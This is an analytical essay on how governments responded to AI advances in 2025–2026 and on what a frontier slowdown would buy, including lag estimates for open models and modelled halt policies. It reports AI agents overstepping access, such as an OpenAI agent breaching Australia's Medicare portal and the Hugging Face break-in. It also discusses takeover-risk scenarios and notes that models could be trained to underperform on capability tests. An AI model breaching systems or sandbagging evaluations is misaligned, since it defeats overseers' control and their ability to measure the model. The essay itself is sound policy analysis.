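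Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, sponsors of the state laws called for further action. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) described the incidents as "a warning shot to us all" and asked the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. They argued that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, but added that such an agreement was no substitute for laws.

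### Washington changes course

The Trump administration spent 2025 removing federal rules on AI and opposing new ones. Its policy changed after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

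That same month, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In October, an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

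This shows that a government can act within weeks when officials are alarmed. The administration used an export law and a framework it called voluntary, so companies could not easily tell what they had to do. The public also could not tell whether officials had used the nineteen days to test the models or fix anything. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

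Trump's public position moved back and forth. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a hoax, in October he announced an AI task force, and in early November he said he didn't mind guardrails. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any robust regulation.

In the November midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI. How much AI affected the results is unclear. Uuk cites a *Financial Times* report that voter surveys linked the result partly to worries about AI and data centers, while the newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few races outside some local contests. Transformer also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and the new Congress does not meet until January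 2027.

### Who could ask questions after the accidents

After the agent incidents of 2026, governments responded faster where they already had a body or a law to use. The UN General Assembly had set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. On 21 September 2026, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed two months earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

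The AI Act gave the European Commission a legal basis for questioning AI companies. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. But three campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained that the law's most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, and to fine companies or remove models if necessary. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also faced criticism over the pace and funding of its enforcement.

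In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning a crackdown, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

The Australian government had begun to prepare in 2024, when it proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI. It lost interest in them while there was no pressure to act, and in December 2025, six months before the breach, it decided to rely mainly on existing laws and a new safety institute. After the breach, three months passed before the government could react, because nobody had told it. Harm can prompt reform only if someone with power finds out about it, which is an argument for making companies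 report incidents while there are still few of them.

### Thirteen years of talks on weapons

Governments came closest to a long head start in AI policy with their talks on autonomous weapons. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, asked every country to halt the production and use of weapons that could choose and kill targets by themselves until an international framework was in place. No general halt followed, but that November the members of a treaty on conventional weapons agreed to discuss them. Few such weapons existed, so diplomats had years to write rules before anyone depended on the technology.

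By 2019 the treaty's members had agreed on eleven nonbinding principles. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal, and countries that were developing autonomous weapons had little reason to hurry. Drones with some ability to find their own targets then appeared in the war in Ukraine.

On 21 November 2026, governments finally agreed to start drafting rules. The experts have two years to do so, and their governments have not decided whether the result will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat, a newsletter. The agreement came when it did partly because an earlier mandate had asked the experts to report in 2026. The spread of drones may also have helped, but it gave more armies a reason to keep the weapons.

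If AI-guided weapons had improved half as fast after 2013, governments would still have disagreed about rules for them, and those that blocked the rules could have done so for longer.

### What the scientists say about speed

More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks.

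Some governments use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need extra oversight. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Developers have since found ways to improve models by having them do more computing when they answer a question, which training thresholds don't measure. Slower progress would have kept these thresholds useful for longer, even if legislators hadn't used the extra time.

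The gap between the pace of AI development and the pace of lawmaking is only one of ten challenges for policymakers that Bengio and colleagues list. A slowdown would directly ease it, and an agreed slowdown might also ease the competition that pushes companies to cut corners. Researchers would have longer to study how models work and to design better tests. But a slowdown would not make companies reveal their training data or internal test results, settle who is liable for harm, or get countries to adopt compatible rules.

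Even this group, which exists to keep governments informed, has trouble keeping up with AI. In its February 2026 report, which used evidence published before December 2025, the group judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a lasting loss of human control. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The judgment may still have been right, because engineers stopped those agents, but a minister who had read only the report would not have expected the break-in.

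### Pressure or preparation

The table lists twelve of these responses with what came just before each.

| Response | Date | What came just before | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | March 2023 | A data leak | Service restored after four weeks |
| China's generative AI rules | July 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | In force |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Revoked in January 2025 |
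| First summit and safety institutes | November 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Institutes renamed in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Three years of drafting, with ChatGPT midway | Partly postponed |
| California's frontier law | September 2025 | A veto and a year of study | In force |
| New York's frontier law | December 2025 | Months of negotiation | Due in January 2027 |
| Trump's order on early access | June 2026 | Mythos Preview | Voluntary, details secret |
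| Export controls on Anthropic's models | June 2026 | Mythos Preview and its successors | Models restored after nineteen days |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | July 2026 | The Grok scandal | Applies since 2 December |
| Australia's planned crackdown | November 2026 | The Medicare breach | Planned |
| UN decision to draft weapons rules | November 2026 | The end of a negotiating mandate | Text due in two years |

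Only three of the twelve government responses followed visible damage. Five followed a striking new model that had not yet harmed many people, which suggests that governments can respond to a demonstration of what AI can do. The other four came mainly from long legislative or diplomatic work.

The case for pressure from AI advances is that it got governments to act when they had been ignoring or resisting the subject. The Trump administration is the best example, because its officials opposed this kind of oversight until Mythos Preview appeared. Nothing in the record suggests that another year without a system like it would have changed their minds.

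But several of the responses made under pressure were improvised, narrow or easy to reverse. One president revoked another's order, and the export controls lasted less than three weeks. This may have more to do with the use of executive action than with the shocks that prompted it. Presidents and regulators can act within days, so they are usually the first to respond to a shock, but their successors can reverse those actions on their own. China's rules and the European image ban also followed shocks, but they are law rather than executive action.

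A narrow rule may still lead to a broader system. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older arrangements for holding people to account, from football referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. The image ban or California's duty to report incidents might develop in the same way. But the study looked at arrangements that survived, so it can't show how many single rules never developed further.

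Preparation seems to have determined what governments could do once they were alarmed. Italy had a privacy law, the European Parliament had a bill in progress and the UN had a panel, while Australia had shelved its plans. Preparation has worked less well without pressure to act. It led to the California and New York laws, but also to unfinished standards, missing national authorities and thirteen years of talks about weapons.

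This is weak evidence that the shocks caused the responses. Leading labs have released new models every few weeks, so almost any response since 2022 would have come soon after one. A better test would start from the shocks and count how many led to no response. Some shocks had the opposite effect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, several governments banned it from official devices, but the main reaction in Washington was a desire to build AI faster.

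Nobody can observe how the same governments would have responded if AI had improved more slowly. Self-driving cars offer a partial substitute, because they arrived years later than their makers had promised. Britain used the delay to prepare a law. Its government asked two law reform bodies for a review in 2018 and received their final report in 2022, and Parliament passed the law in 2024, before any company was running a driverless taxi service there. In the United States, the House passed a bill on self-driving cars in 2017, but the Senate never did. By the end of 2025, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, and Congress still had not passed a national law for them. Both countries had the same delay, so the difference came from how their governments used it.

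## What a slowdown at the frontier would and would not delay

A slowdown at the frontier would not directly affect the spread of existing models. A quarter of American businesses were using AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup found that 16% of American employees used it at work every day in the third quarter. If the frontier had stopped then, most businesses would still not have adopted their first AI system, and schools, courts and labor agencies would have had years of work ahead to deal with the consequences as they did.

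### How quickly a new model changes anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even large advances in AI will change the economy over decades. Developers first have to turn a new model into useful products. Firms then have to buy them and reorganize their work, and in fields such as medicine they have to show that the products are safe. How fast people and organizations change therefore limits how fast AI affects the economy, however quickly the models improve. McKinsey's 2026 survey fits this account, since the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%.

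If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a model's main effects come long after its release, as they did with the electric motor, so slowing frontier development would add little to the time institutions already have to adapt.

Agents weaken this argument because they can operate the software a company already has, which leaves the company less to rebuild. AI companies are also the first to use their new models, including in their own research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, finds good evidence of rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this would speed up AI development. If the speedup were large, one of the largest effects of a new model would not require anyone outside the company to adopt it.

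Attackers don't have to reorganize a hospital or persuade a regulator. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the group's findings, reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The slow part was getting the update to users, which is the defenders' job.

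The argument from slow diffusion is therefore much stronger for jobs and schools than for hacking. Delaying the next model would do little to help labor ministries deal with the last one, but it could matter a lot to a power company that has to defend itself within weeks of a new attack.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). This is the time institutions have between when frontier models gain a dangerous capability and when widely available models do. During it, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

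The buffer closes because a given level of capability gets cheaper to reach. Training the best model takes an enormous cluster of chips, so governments can hope to keep track of who does it. But a government worried about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, has to watch more and more people each year. Toner writes that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that controls on nuclear weapons have been very costly, and have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

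Toner would rather use the buffer than try to keep dangerous capabilities scarce forever. It could be used, for example, to help utilities rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that developers keep a new capability private for longer, or that forecasters identify it earlier so that preparation starts before the capability exists. She doubts that this would be enough if AI advanced very quickly, and she does not offer it as an answer to AI systems escaping human control.

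*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Holding diffusion fixed is useful because harm can also fall when fewer people have the technology, even if institutions have done nothing.

### How far behind the followers are

The length of the buffer depends largely on how far followers lag behind the frontier, especially developers who let anyone download their models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures this lag for hacking by comparing models on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, the best downloadable model AISI tested, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and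 as one released nearly seven months earlier on the long attacks. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

Researchers get different answers depending on what they test:

| Source | Followers and skill tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Downloadable models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Downloadable models, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Downloadable models, general ability | 4 months |
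| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |

Epoch gets its four-month figure by counting a downloadable model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the downloadable model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The figure may still be too low, because it leaves out models that the leading companies keep to themselves, and because developers of downloadable models seem to train harder for public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. On the other hand, AISI's tests may understate what downloadable models can do, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, as a determined attacker might.

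A follower that is close behind overall can also be far behind in the skill that worries governments. In May 2026 Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later China's Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026). American and British government testers then examined the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

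### What a halt buys when a follower keeps going

Suppose the next dangerous capability is due in 6 months and the leading companies halt for 12. A follower that the halt does not bind is 8 months behind and keeps its usual pace. The leaders will now reach the capability in month 18, but the follower will reach it in month 14, just as it would have done anyway. The halt therefore buys 8 months, not 12. In general,

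*months bought = the smaller of the halt and the follower lag*

The halt also shortens the buffer. The table assumes that the follower lets anyone download its model as soon as it is ready.

| | No halt | 3-month halt | 12-month halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders reach the capability | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 18 |
| Follower reaches and releases it | Month 14 | Month 14 | Month 14 |
| Capability first exists | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 14 |
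| Adaptation buffer | 8 months | 5 months | None |

Criminals can download the capability in month 14 in all three cases, so each month the halt delays its first appearance gives defenders one less month to study it before criminals have it. Project Glasswing depended on such a head start. With a 12-month halt, its members would get the model on the same day as everyone else.

How much this matters depends on whether people can prepare without the new model. A government can train investigators or require backups based on a good forecast, so it still has 14 months for that work. Finding the particular flaws that the new model could exploit is much harder without it. The halt also does more good when the danger comes from the model itself rather than from its users. A model that might escape its developer's control is dangerous from the day it exists, so delaying it by eight months also delays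 that danger by eight months.

A slowdown by the leaders also slows a follower that relies on copying them. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project a week after the employees' letter, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered.

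At the top of that range, a follower that needs 12 months to make 8 months' worth of progress is moving at two-thirds of its usual speed. In the example, it would catch up with the leaders just as their halt ended. If both then worked at their usual pace, they would reach the capability in month 18. The halt would delay the capability by the full 12 months, but the leaders would have used up their whole lead and there would still be no buffer.

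Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. It tentatively estimates that a follower needs several times less computing power if it trains on the outputs of a leader's models, which narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it. Followers also copy leaders' ideas. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other developers had their own within months.

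Leaders who halted development but kept selling their existing models would help followers reach the present frontier, but not pass it. Beyond that point, followers would have to run their own experiments with much less computing power than the leaders have, so today's estimates of how far followers lag probably understate how much time a long halt would buy.

### Catching up after a halt

A halt can also lose its value after it ends if chips and ideas have accumulated in the meantime. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model that can be used to estimate this loss. In the model, a company working at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. The company's computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the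 computing power it uses for research doubles the speed of that research.

At a constant share of computing power, research speed therefore doubles every year, apart from any help the AI itself gives. The research a company gets done between month *a* and month *b* is proportional to

*2^(b/12) − 2^(a/12)*

The full path from month 0 to month 18 takes 1.83 units of research. If the company halts for a year and then returns to its usual share, it completes those 1.83 units shortly after month 23, so the halt delays the end by only about five months. Once it resumes, the company covers the full path in about 11 months instead of 18, so institutions have to deal with faster change.

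In this model, the company could follow its original path exactly a year late by using one-eighth of its computing power for research instead of half. A rule that limited research after the halt would therefore preserve the whole delay. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, similarly recommends in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that restraint apply at each new level of capability instead of ending with a single pause. But the temptation to break the rule grows with the number of chips available. The AI Futures Project calls unused computing power "dry tinder" and worries more about it under a long international agreement than under a short American one.

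Catch-up may be smaller than the calculation implies. Gan assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate during a slowdown, but investors might pay for fewer if the models stopped improving. Better algorithms also depend on experiments, which account for most of the computing that AI companies pay for, according to Epoch. A halt that stopped these experiments would therefore slow progress on algorithms too. Some work would continue, since people could still find cheaper ways to run existing models and companies could prepare training data for later.

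### Slowing early or late

People who favor a slowdown disagree about when it should begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing would be right once AI can fully automate programming. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think starting now would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit.

The main argument for delaying a slowdown is that safety researchers can use the time better once they have more capable models to study and to help with the work. The danger may also come late. In Gan's scenario, AI moves through the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, which carry three-quarters of the risk. Slowing down earlier could use up time that would be more valuable in those final months.

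But a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognize the milestone only after companies have passed it. Starting early also gives officials practice. Carlsmith adds that the danger of engineered diseases may rise as AI spreads, which would make a later pause riskier than an earlier one.

Legislatures have a stronger reason than researchers to want time early. Slowing the last three months to a quarter of normal speed would stretch them to a year, which is less time than most major laws take. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's proposal, one reader roughly guessed that a new American law on pacing would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Emergency laws can pass in days, but agencies would still need staff and legal powers to enforce them. The AI Futures Project recommends testing moderate limits immediately so that stricter ones are ready when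 needed.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules for American companies. The rules differ in how much new AI the public would see while the frontier slowed, and therefore in what institutions could learn.

| Rule | Example | What institutions could learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power serves customers | Wider use of existing models |
| Minimum shares | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Wider use, published safety research and slowly improving models |
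| Lag on research models | Only models trained at least nine months ago may help with AI research | New models, possibly before developers use them for research |
| Risk cap | At most a 1% existential risk per company each month | Outside assessments and new models, at an unpredictable pace |

A pause, or a minimum share of computing power for customers, could speed up diffusion. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, cites one leading company's accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. If that company had to reserve 70% of its computing power for customers, they would get at least two and a half times as much as before. Prices would probably fall, and more firms would use AI. Regulators would see more of how people use existing models, but workers whose jobs those models can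 do might have less time to adjust. A government worried mainly about jobs would want to slow deployment instead, which some of the economic models support.

Under the minimum shares, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. The AI Futures Project chose this rule because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company has little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research if its competitors can read the results. Publication would also give regulators and outside researchers evidence that companies now keep to themselves.

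The nine-month lag on research models could also give institutions some experience with a model before companies use it to help design its successors. Companies now often use a model internally before anyone outside has seen it. The lag would provide this experience only if companies released their models to the public during those nine months.

The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run risk cap would be best, because it slows companies most when the danger is greatest and rewards them for making their models safer. Minimum shares gain most of their time at lower levels of capability. But a risk cap needs competent outside assessors with deep access to each company, and nobody can prove an assessor's judgment wrong before a catastrophe. Companies would press assessors for low risk estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The group suggests starting with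 simpler rules while the assessors gain experience. Institutions might therefore benefit most from a pause if they used it to build the body that would administer the next rule.

### What the modeling adds

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's own example to ask whether a government could promise both to cap risk and to limit delay. In that example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and the United States can reach any level of capability up to 12 months late without being overtaken by a rival.

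Gan's scenario caps risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times the cap, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. If all computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could ensure that the company meets the cap with at most 12 months of delay.

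One policy that keeps both promises puts all computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the original path, with a small share for capability research and the rest for safety. It works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. This policy protects people best in this scenario, but customers get nothing from the company for 30 months. Institutions would also gain the least new experience under it, because courts, employers and schools could learn only from other companies' models or from downloadable ones.

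Rules with fixed shares set when each capability arrives but leave the risk uncertain, so institutions can plan around a date. A risk cap limits the risk instead, which makes the date depend on how safety research goes. If it goes badly, the next model comes later, and a ministry might finish a retraining program years before anyone needs it.

Some rules would make AI safer without giving institutions any extra time. In the companion paper, Gan finds that moving computing power from customers to safety research could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. Legislators would gain time only if the computing power came from capability research.

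All these percentages follow from the AI Futures Project's guesses and Gan's assumptions. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of an AI takeover. The model also leaves out the rival's behavior and assumes companies obey the rules.

### Measuring the frontier

Companies that agree to slow down also need to agree on what they are slowing. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested a metric that came from Pachocki, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. Better models have lower perplexity.

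Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought relying on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

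The AI Futures Project suggests combining many tests into one index and keeping some of them private. Companies could still train a model to do badly on the tests, so auditors would need access to unreleased models and the companies' training records. It is also hard to tell from a combined index which institutions need to prepare. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and much worse at hacking, and a model with the opposite strengths could overwhelm a country's cyber defenses while its overall score stayed under the limit.
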